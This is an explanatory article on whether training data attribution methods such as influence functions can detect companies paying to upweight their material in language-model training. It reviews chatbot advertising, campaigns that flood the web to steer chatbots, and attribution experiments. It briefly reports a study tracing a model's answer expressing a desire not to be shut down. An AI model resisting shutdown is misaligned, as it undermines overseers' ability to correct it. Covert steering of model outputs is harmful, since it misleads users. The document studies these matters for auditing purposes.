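# Can training data attribution detect purchased commercial influence inside model weights?

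## Paid influence in model weights and what an auditor has to prove

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its answers depend on its weights, billions of numbers set during training that stay fixed while people use the model. Training data attribution is a family of methods for estimating which training texts caused a model to behave in a given way. Researchers built these methods mostly to understand and debug models, but they might also help expose advertising that no user can see. In this kind of advertising, a company pays an AI developer to emphasize the company's material in training, and the finished model then favors its products.

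Suppose the owner of a small bakery asks a chatbot which accounting software to buy. The model recommends one vendor, call it Tallybrook, and gives sensible reasons. The answer isn't labeled as an advertisement. Tallybrook may make the best product for small shops, the model may have learned from thousands of people who praised it online, or Tallybrook may have paid. The answer could read the same in every case, so reading it more closely won't show whether Tallybrook paid.

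### How training can build in a preference

Developers usually train a model in stages. The first and largest is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text from a huge corpus, much of it from the web. At each step, the training software compares the model's prediction with the actual text, computes a penalty called the loss, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then applies the same procedure to a much smaller set of example answers, which the model learns to imitate. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of answers to the same question, one marked better, and makes the better answer more probable relative to the worse one. Many developers also use reinforcement learning, in which a scoring system rewards answers that the model writes itself, so bias in the scores would affect the model much as bias in the DPO pairs would.

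Tallybrook's material could count for more at any of these stages. Upweighting means making some training data count for more, by repeating it, sampling it more often or multiplying its loss. In symbols, training looks for weights that make the sum

w₁L₁ + w₂L₂ + w₃L₃ + …

as small as possible, where L is the loss on each document and w is how much that document counts. Ten copies of Tallybrook's help pages, a sampling rate ten times the normal one and a loss multiplier of ten all raise w for those pages from 1 to about 10. To a first approximation they have the same effect on the model.

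Copies, sampling rates and loss multipliers leave different traces, though. Anyone who has the corpus can count the copies in it. A sampling rate appears in the training run's settings and in the sampling log, the developer's record of which data it used, in what order and how many times. A loss multiplier may appear only in a line of training code. If the developer used a sampling rate or a loss multiplier instead of copies, an auditor who received only the corpus would find each Tallybrook page there once.

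The later stages offer more direct routes. In SFT, the developer could add a few hundred example answers that recommend Tallybrook whenever someone asks about bookkeeping. In DPO, it could pair two answers that differ only in the vendor they name and mark the Tallybrook answer as better. It could also avoid writing anything new by sampling more often from existing pairs in which the better answer happens to mention Tallybrook.

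Developers routinely upweight data for ordinary reasons. They may train on encyclopaedias, textbooks and good code several times, but on a typical web page once or never. A heavy weight on one source is therefore not enough to show wrongdoing or prove intent.

### Commercial influence outside the weights

Most ways to sell influence over a chatbot don't change its weights. A labelled advertisement appears next to the answer. A system prompt, the instructions that a developer or business customer places before a conversation, could tell the model to mention Tallybrook first. Many chatbots also search the web or a document index before they answer, which is called retrieval, and a sponsor could pay for a higher rank among the documents that the model reads. Qiu and Mei (2026), in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, point out that users can't see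 this last kind of influence, because the response reads as organic even when a bid influenced the retrieval.

*LLM Advertisement based on Neuron Auctions* (2026) identifies "brand-specific neurons", parts of a model whose activity affects how readily it recommends a particular advertiser, and proposes auctioning the right to increase their activity. Stronger interventions made the brand more present in the model's responses. But the intervention acts on the model's activity while it writes and does not involve the training data.

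The developer can switch off any of these by deleting the system prompt, restoring the normal search ranking or no longer adjusting the neurons, then run the baker's question through the same weights again and compare the answers. A preference in the weights can't be switched off this way. A business that builds its own product on those weights also gets the preference, even if it writes its own system prompt and carries no advertising.

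### What the companies promise about advertising

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on February 9, 2026, for logged-in adults on its Free and Go tiers. In *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), it promised that ads would be clearly labelled "sponsored", stay visually separate from the answer, and "not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you". OpenAI picks ads by matching them with the topic of the conversation and the user's past chats and ad interactions. By October 21, the programme covered 89 countries, and more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes ad selection as a separate process from reply generation. OpenAI has also begun testing Sponsored Agents, which let users who click an ad chat with an agent sponsored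 by a business, according to its *Reimagining advertising with AI*.

Qiu and Mei collected official descriptions of advertising in other assistants as of May 2026. Microsoft places ads in Copilot below the organic response, chooses them using the whole conversation, and introduces them with an "ad voice" that explains the connection. Google shows ads above, below and, in some markets, within AI Overviews, the generated summaries in its search results, drawing them from its existing ad campaigns and auctions. *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026) notes that Google also uses the text of the generated answer, along with the query, when it serves these ads. In these accounts, ads are chosen partly from the conversation and do not change it. Qiu and Mei knew of no publicly documented production system with an open auction for placing sponsored content in the generated text itself.

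Anthropic promises more in *Claude is a space to think*. It commits to keeping its assistant Claude free of ads, with no sponsored links beside conversations, no advertiser influence on responses and no third-party product placements that users did not ask for. If it ever needs to revisit this approach, Anthropic says it will be "transparent about our reasons for doing so".

Anthropic's promise probably covers influence through the weights, since it rules out responses that advertisers influence, whatever the mechanism. OpenAI's central sentence is about ads, and a company could privately pay to have some data weighted more heavily in training without buying an ad. But OpenAI also promises that answers will remain "independent and unbiased", which would be very hard to reconcile with such a deal. Outsiders have to take these promises on trust until there is a way to test them.

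### Has anyone sold influence over training data?

A limited search of news coverage up to early December 2026 found no documented case of an AI developer selling extra weight in its training data, but it did find an active market in related practices.

The closest thing to an offer from inside a developer is a set of discussions at OpenAI before it launched ads. Search Engine Roundtable's *ChatGPT Ads May Prioritize Sponsored Content In AI Responses* (2025) quotes a December 2025 report by The Information that staff had considered giving sponsored information "preferential treatment" in ChatGPT's responses. Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT could prioritize sponsored content as part of ad strategy* says they also discussed a sidebar of ads and ads that appear only once a conversation turns to shopping. These discussions were about a product, with no sale and no mention of training, and the version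 OpenAI launched two months later kept ads out of the answer.

The Decoder describes a leaked pitch deck for an earlier OpenAI programme, the "Preferred Publisher Program", under which OpenAI would pay media outlets and display them more prominently in ChatGPT in exchange for training on their current content and archives. OpenAI disputed the deck's accuracy. Still, such a deal would be awkward for an auditor, because the same contract could include both a licence to train on a publisher's archive and a favour to that publisher.

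In other cases, the buyers pay third parties. Digiday's *Time has started serving ads to AI agents* reports that *Time* magazine now sells advertisements meant for AI systems, and that Ally Bank and the Project Management Institute are among the first customers. The ads are question-and-answer texts about the brand, labeled "sponsored content" and placed on stripped-down copies of *Time*'s pages. Crawlers from Anthropic, OpenAI and Perplexity receive them, according to MarTech's *Time’s AI-only ads may be marketing’s next frontier*. Jonah Goodhart, whose company Mobian makes the ads, told Digiday, "When you influence ChatGPT, you're influencing potentially all of ChatGPT." The ads are mainly meant for chatbots to retrieve when they answer questions. It is unclear whether any of the ads will also end up in training data.

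The trade in commercial influence is cruder in China. For a consumer-rights broadcast in March 2026, an industry insider used commercial software to invent a smartwatch, the Apollo-9, and spread fake reviews of it. A popular chatbot was recommending the watch within hours, and several platforms were recommending it three days later. That speed suggests the fake reviews worked through retrieval, since developers don't retrain their models within hours. China Media Project's *AI Poisoning* (2026) reports that such services cost 3,600 to 32,800 yuan (about $520 to $4,765) for three months, and that one provider claimed more than 200 clients in a year.

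The closest case to paid influence in model weights is political. The Israeli government hired Clock Tower X, the firm of former Trump campaign manager Brad Parscale, to build websites that would shape chatbots' answers. Washington Examiner's *Israel funds front websites* cites a contract that ties the firm's evaluation to "sentiment movement" among the people it reaches, and Parscale confirmed the aim to the paper. Quincy Institute's *Israel Is Paying Millions to Train AI Chatbots* (2026) puts the contract at $46.5 million and notes that most of the sites, which are meant to be read by machines, get only a few hundred visitors a month. Parscale's team claimed success but declined to provide data. Disinformation experts who reviewed the news outlet Drop Site's analysis of chatbot queries and training data thought the campaign was working.

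In the last three cases the money went to a publisher, a software seller or a campaign firm, and no AI developer took part. This is some evidence that buyers of influence currently pay companies other than AI developers. It is weaker evidence that developers make no secret deals, because a developer that sold influence over training would have a strong reason to hide it, and its users would see no sign of it.

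### Influence as a difference between two models

To say that Tallybrook's payment influenced the model is to compare the model with another one, in which the payment never happened. Qiu and Mei make this comparison their definition. They write x for a product, u for the user's preferences, c for the context and π for an intervention on the process that generates answers. Commercial influence is then

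P(x | do(π), u, c) − P(x | do(∅), u, c),

the probability that the system recommends or the user selects the product with the intervention in place, minus the same probability with no intervention. The "do" is standard notation in the study of causes, and it means that somebody sets π from outside, as in an experiment, while everything else runs as usual. The shift must also serve an identifiable commercial interest. Their own case studies are about retrieval and about agents that choose tools for the user, but the definition carries over to training if π is the decision to upweight Tallybrook's material.

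Suppose an auditor asks the model for accounting software in 1,000 fresh conversations and it names Tallybrook in 340 of them. The auditor can then estimate that the model names Tallybrook 34% of the time, to within about three percentage points. The influence is four points if the model would have named Tallybrook 30% of the time without the payment, but 29 points if it would have done so only 5% of the time. Asking the same model more questions would make the 34% estimate more precise, but wouldn't show how often the model would have named Tallybrook without the payment.

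The other number is hard to get because the model it describes normally doesn't exist. To create it, someone would have to repeat the training run with Tallybrook's material at its ordinary weight and everything else unchanged. That could mean repeating the largest part of the computation if the material was used in pretraining, but much less if it was used in SFT or DPO and the developer kept a checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights, from just before that stage. An outsider usually can't do either kind of rerun. A rival's model is a poor substitute, and so is last year's version of the same model, because many other things have changed since. Even a faithful rerun would differ a little from the original because training involves random choices, such as the order of the data.

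Tallybrook's pages were on the public web and would have entered the corpus without any payment. If Tallybrook bought anything, it was the increase in their weight from 1 to 10, so the right baseline keeps the pages in the corpus at a weight of 1. Deleting them altogether would measure their total effect, including the part that didn't depend on payment.

Qiu and Mei sort influence into four tiers by what it changes: which product the model mentions, how it frames the subject, which action it steers the user towards, and what the user comes to prefer over time. Each tier is harder to detect than the one before. Even at the first, they cite a finding by Tang and colleagues that 49% of users could not detect ads woven into a chatbot's responses. Framing shows how a product can gain without any change in how the model compares it with its rivals. Writing X for a framing, they break the probability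 of the product into

P(x | u, c) = Σ P(x | X, u, c) · P(X | u, c),

where the sum runs over the possible framings. Suppose the model names Tallybrook in 40% of the answers that treat accounting software as a cloud subscription, and in 5% of the rest. If half of all answers take the cloud framing, Tallybrook appears in 22.5% of them. Push that framing to 80% of answers and Tallybrook's share rises to 33%, although the model treats it exactly as before within each framing. A preference in the weights could operate at any tier. Product mentions are simply the easiest to count.

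Qiu and Mei also distinguish influence by who is behind it. In paid advertising, an outside company pays the platform. In self-preferencing, the platform favours its own products, without needing any payment. In third-party steering, an outsider works on the model without the platform's cooperation, as the sellers of the fake smartwatch reviews did. The effects can look much the same, but they assign each a different remedy: disclosure for paid advertising, antitrust enforcement for self-preferencing and platform security for steering. If Tallybrook had flooded the web with flattering reviews and the developer had unknowingly scraped them, Tallybrook would have spent money and the weights would have shifted, but the developer would have sold nothing. Purchased influence here requires that a company paid for its material to count for more in training.

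### The four claims

An auditor who suspects such a deal has to prove four separate things: that the preference exists, that certain data caused it, that the developer deliberately upweighted that data, and that the developer did so because of payment.

The preference is the easiest to show. Black-box access, meaning the ability to query the model without seeing its weights or training data, can be enough if the auditor asks many varied questions and counts how often the model names each brand. To show that the preference is in the weights, the auditor also has to rule out web search and hidden instructions, so it is better to test a version of the model with both turned off than the consumer app. The auditor then needs a baseline for comparison, because a model that mostly names the market leader may only be repeating what most people write.

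Showing which data caused the preference is much harder. The cause could be Tallybrook's own pages, customers' reviews, or a batch of DPO pairs that rewarded short, confident answers and happened to favour well-known names. Brand preferences can also be organic, arising from ordinary training without payment or intent, sometimes when the data contains very little text about the brand.

Even if the auditor traces the preference to Tallybrook's help pages, the pages may have had that effect at an ordinary sampling weight. If the corpus contains ten copies, other websites may have mirrored the pages and the developer's software may have failed to remove the duplicates. Evidence that the developer deliberately upweighted the pages would be in the sampling logs, the training code and the messages of the people who set the sampling weights.

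An engineer might have deliberately upweighted the help pages for an innocent reason, such as that they explain double-entry bookkeeping unusually well. Only contracts, invoices, correspondence or testimony can tie the decision to money, and an auditor's legal powers determine whether they can demand such evidence. An auditor might instead start with a leaked contract that proves the payment, but they would still have to show that the model changed, since a developer can take money for an effect it fails to deliver.

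Training data attribution addresses the causal claim. Most of it is based on the leave-one-out effect, which is how much a behaviour, such as the probability of naming Tallybrook, would change if the developer removed one training example and trained the model again. Retraining for each of billions of documents is impractical, so the methods estimate the effect. Influence functions do so from gradients, the directions in which each example pushes the weights. Other methods compare the model's internal activity on a training example with its activity during the behaviour, or just look for similar wording. The methods usually produce a list of training examples ranked by score. A Tallybrook page near the top would be a lead on what caused the recommendation, but the score doesn't show who wanted the page there or why. Most of these methods also need both the weights and the training data, which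 the makers of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini don't release, so researchers have had to test the methods mainly on small or fully open models.

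## A controlled test of influence functions on data with known effects

To test an attribution method, researchers need a case where they already know which data caused the behaviour, and an ordinary model doesn't provide one. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) created such cases by training language models with and without the sentences that carry a particular fact or grammatical pattern, then checked whether influence functions ranked those sentences near the top.

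### From one document to one answer

Influence functions are an old tool from statistics. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted them to modern machine learning. Their derivation starts from a training set of n documents. Write L(z, θ) for the loss on document z when the model's weights are θ. Training looks for the weights θ* that make the average loss as small as possible:

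J(θ) = (1/n) [L(z₁, θ) + L(z₂, θ) + … + L(zₙ, θ)].

Measuring the leave-one-out effect of every document directly would take n training runs. Koh and Liang instead change how much z counts by a tiny amount ε and use calculus to work out where the weights would move. The new objective is

J(θ) + ε L(z, θ).

Setting ε to −1/n removes document z by cancelling its share of the average. A positive ε upweights z, which is what Tallybrook would be paying for, so the same calculation covers both cases.

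At a minimum the gradient is zero, so ∇J(θ*) = 0 before the change. Call the resulting shift in the weights δ. The new minimum has to satisfy

∇J(θ* + δ) + ε ∇L(z, θ* + δ) = 0.

For a small shift, the first term is about Hδ. Here H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that records how sharply the average loss curves in each direction. The second term is about ε∇L(z, θ*). Solving for δ gives

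δ ≈ −ε H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*).

What remains is to get from the weights to an answer. Let q be the baker's question followed by the answer "Tallybrook", so that a low loss on q means the model is likely to name Tallybrook. The loss on q changes by about its own gradient times δ. With ε = −1/n, the estimated change in that loss from removing z is

(1/n) ∇L(q, θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*).

The factor 1/n is the same for every document, so researchers usually drop it and call the rest the influence score, I(z, q). A positive score means that removing z would make the Tallybrook answer less likely, so z supports the answer.

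The gradient ∇L(z, θ*) measures how much training on the document would change the weights. It is large for a page that the model still predicts badly and near zero for one that it has fully learned. Multiplying it by the gradient for the answer gives a high score when learning the page and learning the answer would change the weights in the same direction. H⁻¹ adjusts for what Koh and Liang call the "resistance" of the other training data. If a million documents depend on some setting of the weights, one page can hardly change it, but if almost none do, a page with the same gradient can change it a lot. One page about an obscure vendor may therefore have more influence than one page about a well-known vendor.

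A toy model illustrates the arithmetic with a single weight, which stores the average of 100 numbers, each 1 if a document favours Tallybrook and 0 if it doesn't. Twenty documents favour it, so the weight is 0.2. With the loss ½(θ − x)², H is 1 and the gradient for a favourable document is 0.2 − 1 = −0.8. The formula predicts that removing one favourable document shifts the weight by −0.0080, and the true shift is −0.0081. If one favourable document instead counts ten times, ε is 9/100 and the formula predicts a weight of 0.272, but the true average is 29/109, or 0.266. The formula is a linear approximation, so it generally gets less accurate as the change gets larger.

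### Where neural networks break the derivation

The derivation requires that training has reached a minimum and that H is positive definite, meaning that the loss curves upwards in every direction. *Steering by Influence* (2026) points out that developers typically stop training modern networks at weights that are neither optimal nor stationary. The loss may then be flat in some directions, which makes H impossible to invert, or curve downwards in others.

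Researchers usually fix this by replacing H with the Gauss–Newton matrix, which leaves out the part of the curvature that can be negative, and then adding a small positive number λ to the curvature in every direction, a step called damping. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), the first application of the method to large language models, uses this fix, as do most later applications.

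The repaired formula no longer estimates quite the same thing as retraining. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) compared influence estimates with real retraining and found that they agreed well for logistic regression, a simple model with a bowl-shaped loss, but poorly for neural networks. Most of the gap came from three differences between the procedures. Retraining starts from scratch while the formula starts from the finished weights, damping holds the weights near where they were, and retraining also changes a network that hadn't finished learning. For most networks, the errors from the straight-line extrapolation and from inverting the matrix were at least ten times smaller.

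Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions are good at estimating how a model would change if it unlearned a document while keeping its other predictions about the same. They argue that this estimate is still useful for finding influential or mislabelled examples. It may also be good enough for ranking pages by suspicion. But purchased influence is the difference between the actual model and the one the developer would have trained without the payment, so an auditor who reported an influence score as the size of that difference would be claiming too much.

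Even the true leave-one-out effect is uncertain, because reruns on identical data give different models. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) proposes comparing the whole range of models that could result with a document and without it. In one small regression problem, removing a data point barely changed the average prediction but made the predictions vary far more from run to run. If Tallybrook's share of recommendations varied between 31% and 34% across reruns on the same data, a single rerun without one help page would provide almost no evidence about that page's effect.

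Mlodozeniec and colleagues also offer some support for influence functions. They show that, under certain assumptions, a more direct method that follows a document's effect through every training step approaches the influence function formula as training gets longer. Their argument doesn't require a bowl-shaped loss, so it may help explain why the scores often work in networks where the original derivation fails.

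### GradSim, TrackStar and K-FAC

H is too large to compute exactly. The smaller of the two models in the Sindlinger experiment has about 125 million weights, so its Hessian would have about 16 quadrillion entries and take up some 62 petabytes at four bytes each. The experiment compares three substitutes for H.

All three first compress the gradients with a fixed random projection, which shrinks the gradient for each weight matrix to a 64-by-64 grid and roughly preserves how similar any two gradients are. After the correction for curvature, the software scales each gradient to length one, so the score becomes a cosine similarity between −1 and 1. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, found this scaling essential, because long, irrelevant passages with large gradients otherwise rank high for many queries. With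 this scaling, the score only ranks documents and no longer estimates how much any of them changed the answer.

GradSim does not correct for curvature. A page scores highly if its compressed gradient points in the same direction as the answer's. This method needs by far the least compute.

Chang and colleagues' TrackStar estimates curvature from how the gradients of both the training texts and the queries vary, and gives less weight to directions that are common to the queries. If an auditor asked 500 questions that all began "Which accounting software should I use for", their gradients would have a lot in common because of that wording. Without the correction, any text phrased like the questions could rank high, whichever vendor it mentioned.

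K-FAC approximates the Gauss–Newton matrix and is, in theory, the most faithful of the three. It treats each layer separately. A layer with 768 inputs and 3,072 outputs has 2.4 million weights, so its full block of the matrix would have 5.6 trillion entries. K-FAC instead stores two much smaller matrices, one for how the layer's inputs vary together and one for how the gradients at its outputs vary together, with about 10 million entries in total. Combining them recovers the full block only if the inputs and gradients are statistically independent, which they generally aren't.

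*Better Hessians Matter* (Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues, 2025) found that better approximations of H consistently gave better attribution in small networks that classify handwritten digits. This wasn't obvious in advance, because so much of the derivation had already failed. Most of K-FAC's error came from inaccurate estimates of how strong the curvature is along each direction. A variant called EK-FAC corrects those estimates with an extra pass over the data. In a smaller trial by Sindlinger and colleagues, however, the correction raised average precision only from 55.9% to 56.1%, so they used plain K-FAC.

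### Training with and without the evidence

The researchers trained models based on GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 design, with about 125 million or 356 million weights. The training text was between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from Common Corpus, a collection of openly licensed text. For each property they wanted to trace, they trained two models from the same initial weights, one on the full corpus and the other on the corpus without the sentences that carried the property.

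Four of the properties were grammatical patterns. One was which quantity words can follow "there are", since English allows "There are few cars" but not "There are all cars". Another was the agreement of reflexive pronouns, as in "The boy hurt himself" rather than "herself". The other two were the word order of questions such as "Which girls ran?" and the use of words like "anymore", which normally need a negation nearby.

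The other properties were facts, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland. The researchers took these from BEAR, a benchmark of 7,731 facts, and kept those whose two entities appeared together in at least ten sentences of the corpus. Only 601 facts qualified in Common Corpus, so they also trained a model on 4.8 billion tokens of English Wikipedia, where 3,221 qualified. To remove a fact that the full model had learned, they deleted every sentence that named both entities. If either entity had fewer than 30,000 mentions, they also deleted the sentences that named it without the other.

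They then confirmed that the deletions lowered accuracy. The main analysis included a sentence pair or fact only if the full model got it right and the filtered model got it wrong. At 5.6 billion tokens, removing the reflexive pronouns cut accuracy on the sentence pairs from 75.0% to 49.9%, which is about chance. Accuracy on facts fell much less, from 18.8% to 15.1% in Common Corpus and from 20.5% to 17.3% in Wikipedia. Only 52 Common Corpus facts and 261 Wikipedia facts met the criterion for the main analysis.

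Some changes went the other way, with the full model getting 30 facts in Common Corpus and 158 in Wikipedia wrong that the filtered model got right. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute these reversals to interference between facts. For example, removing "Warsaw" from the corpus can make "Prague" the model's top answer to the question about the Czech Republic. Brands could interfere in the same way, so removing one vendor's pages might make the model more likely to name its rival. But random differences between training runs could also explain some of the reversals. If such differences flip facts equally often in both directions, they could account for more than half of the facts that passed the check. Training each model several times would have settled this.

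### Asking about one brand against another

A high score for the Tallybrook answer can come from anything that makes the answer more likely, including text that teaches the model to write fluent sentences about software. Contrastive queries remove some of this. The auditor writes two answers that differ only in the property of interest and subtracts one score from the other:

ΔI(z) = I(z, right answer) − I(z, wrong answer).

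For a brand, nobody has to know which answer is right. The auditor can use "For a small bakery, I'd recommend Tallybrook" and the same sentence with a rival, call it Ledgerby. These invented scores show what the subtraction does:

| Training text | Score for Tallybrook | Score for Ledgerby | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| General guide to bookkeeping for shops | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.01 |
| Review that recommends Tallybrook over Ledgerby | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
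| Tallybrook help page about invoices | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.22 |
| Directory entry with Tallybrook's address | 0.28 | 0.03 | 0.25 |

The general guide falls from first place to last, as it should, since it helps both vendors equally. But the directory entry rises to first, because subtracting the scores isolates what differs between the two answers, which here is mostly the vendor's name. The entry contains one of the two names and none of the content the answers share, while the review loses points for mentioning the rival it argues against.

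The idea comes from *Contrastive Error Attribution for Finetuned Language Models*, in which Ladhak, Durmus and Hashimoto (2022) used it to trace errors in models that summarise news. They planted errors by swapping names in the training summaries, so that an article about England came with a summary about China. The 2,383 England–China swaps made up 1.2% of the training data. Existing gradient-based methods found the planted examples less reliably than BM25, a standard keyword-search score. The full contrastive method reached a mean average precision of 0.93 on the planted errors (1 is perfect). This is encouraging because the errors resemble a planted brand preference, but the method included other improvements besides the contrast. The models also learned the errors in fine-tuning, where there is far less data to search than in pretraining.

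One pair of answers is weak evidence for an audit, because Ledgerby might be unusual in some way. An auditor could average over many questions and several rivals. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (Dai, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) does something similar for grammar, combining several hundred sentence pairs into one query that gives more weight to pairs on which the model is unsure or wrong.

An auditor could also keep the name fixed and contrast "I'd recommend Tallybrook" with "I'd avoid Tallybrook". A directory entry should support both about equally, so it should rank lower. The closest test in the Sindlinger experiment is the one with "anymore", where both sentences contain the word and only the negation differs. In that test, ranking by the contrast did much better than ranking by the correct sentence alone.

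### How often the scores found the right data

The main measure was precision among the top ten, which is how many of the ten training sentences with the highest contrast for a query carried the property. These are the results for the grammatical patterns in the 5.6-billion-token model, with BM25 for comparison.

| Pattern | Sentence pairs | GradSim | TrackStar | K-FAC | BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
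| "There are few…" | 69 | 76.7% | 77.8% | 85.5% | below K-FAC |
| "anymore" and similar words | 33 | 34.5% | 45.2% | 50.9% | below K-FAC |
| Question word order | 191 | 37.1% | 15.4% | 50.4% | level with K-FAC |
| Reflexive pronouns | 354 | 11.9% | 20.1% | 30.3% | 100% |

K-FAC did best on every pattern, but its precision ranged from 30% to 86%, and the higher figures are based on few pairs. The filters used to identify hits were also imperfect. In a hand-checked sample, only 62% of the sentences selected by the filter for question word order had the pattern, and the filter missed 38% of the sentences with the pattern.

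For facts, precision reached at most 35% in Common Corpus and 26% in Wikipedia, with TrackStar slightly ahead of K-FAC. This is still far better than chance, because the methods searched a sample of five million sentences, and a fact with 100 supporting sentences would account for about one in 50,000 of them. A list in which a quarter of the entries state the relevant connection is useful for finding leads, but it is weak evidence that a particular page caused an answer.

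BM25 ranks texts by the words they share with the query, giving rare words more weight, without using the model. The reflexive pronoun test, on which it scored perfectly, favored it because the two sentences differ in a single pronoun and the researchers had also identified the target sentences by matching words. It did poorly on facts because the contrast cancels the shared words and leaves only the answer, so BM25 can't tell a sentence about Paris and France from any other sentence about France. It improved substantially when the researchers dropped the contrast and ranked by the correct answer alone. An auditor should therefore run the keyword search without the contrast before concluding that an influence score has found something the search would miss.

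For facts, the influence methods gained little from contrasting the correct answer with a competing one, since ranking by the correct answer alone gave nearly the same lists. Brand questions seem more like facts than grammar because the competing answers differ in a name, so replacing Tallybrook with Ledgerby may not help much.

### Pages that merely mention the brand

Precision for facts was low, and many of the top-ten sentences matched the fact only in part. With K-FAC on the Wikipedia model, 66% of them contained only one of the fact's two entities, and 19% contained both. For the fact that Paris is the capital of France, most would mention Paris or France but not both. Other sentences had the right relation but the wrong entities, such as a sentence about the capital of Germany.

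About 22% of the top-ranked sentences were fragments without a finite verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Most of these named a correct entity. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute the fragments' high rank to the scaling of gradients to length one, which gives a single name in a very short text a lot of weight. Without this scaling, long irrelevant passages would appear on the list.

The same problem could arise with a brand. Suppose Tallybrook paid the developer to upweight 200 articles that compare accounting software and conclude that small shops should choose Tallybrook. The corpus would also contain press datelines, job advertisements, page footers and directory entries that name Tallybrook. If attribution works the same way for brand queries as for factual ones, many of these bare mentions could outrank the articles that taught the model the preference. The auditor might see a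 list of harmless mentions and conclude that the preference was organic.

Such scraps can still affect the model's answers, so they aren't necessarily errors. In a test with an 8-billion-weight model, Chang and colleagues trained the finished model for one more step on a retrieved sentence and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose. Sentences that state the fact, according to the dataset's automatically generated labels, raised it by 0.52% on average, and the sentences BM25 retrieved raised it by 0.41%. TrackStar's sentences raised it by 0.90%, although they stated the fact less often than BM25's did. A model can learn to say "Paris" partly by seeing the word often, and it could learn to say "Tallybrook" the same way.

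Dai and colleagues tested the same idea for grammar by retraining. They trained five small models with 67 million weights each and identified the 60,000 most influential sentences that did *not* contain a given grammatical pattern. They then removed those sentences and retrained from scratch. Accuracy on the pattern fell further than when they removed random sentences of the same length and similar word frequency. This held for all 15 patterns in all five models, with a median extra drop of about 12 percentage points. Removing the sentences that BM25 chose reduced accuracy less.

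Removing the sentences chosen for one pattern lowered accuracy on that pattern by a median of 11.4 points, but on other patterns by only 0.3. So highly ranked text that never shows the behaviour directly can still cause it. Dai and colleagues caution, however, that their result doesn't mean the scores predict how much retraining would change. Because they tested large sets, the result also doesn't establish that any single sentence on the list had an effect.

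For rarer entities in the Sindlinger experiment, the researchers deleted sentences that named only one entity, and the filtered model then failed on the fact. Yet when an influence method ranked such sentences highly, they counted them as misses. The 35% and 26% figures may therefore understate how often the methods found data that mattered, though they fairly measure how often the methods found text that an outsider would recognise as evidence.

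### How far the results carry over

Sindlinger and colleagues say it is unclear whether the same patterns hold in larger models or other architectures, and their largest model is tiny by current standards. They cite earlier work in which larger models drew on more abstract similarities between texts. That could help an auditor if fewer bare mentions reached the top of the list. It could also make the audit harder if the real causes of a brand preference looked even less like text about the brand.

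Because of the compute required, they also trained and scored with a single random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in a run. They trained a separate model from scratch for each pattern and corpus size, which guards against one unlucky run distorting all the results but doesn't show how much the ranking for a given query would change with a different seed.

The sampling probably inflated the results for facts. For each fact, the researchers kept all the sentences that supported it and mixed them with only five million others. The full Common Corpus training set had 146 million sentences, so roughly 29 times as many irrelevant sentences could take the same ten places. In Wikipedia, about 39 times as many could. Precision would very likely be lower on either full set.

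The researchers deleted every repeated sentence from Common Corpus before training, because these methods are known to be less reliable at attributing behaviour to duplicated data. Their test therefore does not cover the simplest form of purchased upweighting, in which the developer puts ten copies of Tallybrook's pages into the corpus.

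## Attribution over a full pretraining corpus, and why repeated data is hard to see

Sindlinger and colleagues searched about five million sentences, using models with at most 356 million weights. A commercial developer's corpus can contain billions of documents, and its models can have hundreds of times as many weights. At that size, attribution scores take a great deal of computation and are very hard to check. Paid upweighting would be hard to detect even with more computing power, because most methods score a document's text without accounting for how many times the model trained on it.

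### A gradient for every document

Researchers need a gradient for every document to compute influence scores, and each gradient contains one number for every weight in the model. For a model with 8 billion weights, each gradient takes up about 32 gigabytes, while the web page it comes from may be only a few kilobytes. Storing the gradients of 365 million pages would take almost 12 million terabytes. Computing them takes roughly as much computation as training on the whole corpus again.

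Researchers have several shortcuts. Random projection, which Sindlinger and colleagues also used, compresses the gradients so that researchers can store them once and reuse them for every later question. Subsampling scores only a random part of the corpus. An auditor who scored one document in a hundred would expect to see about five pages from a vendor that had 500 in the corpus. Pre-filtering runs a quick search first, usually by keyword, and computes gradients only for the matches. An auditor might keep only the documents that mention Tallybrook, but that would exclude any document that influenced the model without mentioning it.

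### Early runs on large models

*Tracing model outputs to the training data* (Anthropic, 2023) describes running influence functions on four models with between 810 million and 52 billion weights. Earlier studies had used models with at most hundreds of millions, according to the paper. In one test, the researchers looked for the training texts that most influenced an answer expressing a desire not to be shut down. For the smallest model, these texts shared phrases with the answer, such as "continue existing", but were otherwise irrelevant. For the largest, they were about survival instinct and humanlike emotions in AIs.

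Influence typically followed a power law, with a small fraction of the training text responsible for most of it. But Anthropic also describes the influence as diffuse, because any single text's influence was much smaller than the information in a typical sentence. A list of top texts can therefore leave much of an answer unexplained. Chang and colleagues point out that the study searched only a small part of the pretraining corpus and covered few questions.

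In 2024, Chang and colleagues searched all the training data of an 8-billion-parameter model. The data was C4, a public collection of web text with 365 million passages and about 160 billion tokens. They compressed each gradient to 65,536 numbers, and the index took up 87 terabytes. Less compression would probably have given better results, but memory limits prevented it. At the same size per document, an index of five billion documents would take up about 1,200 terabytes.

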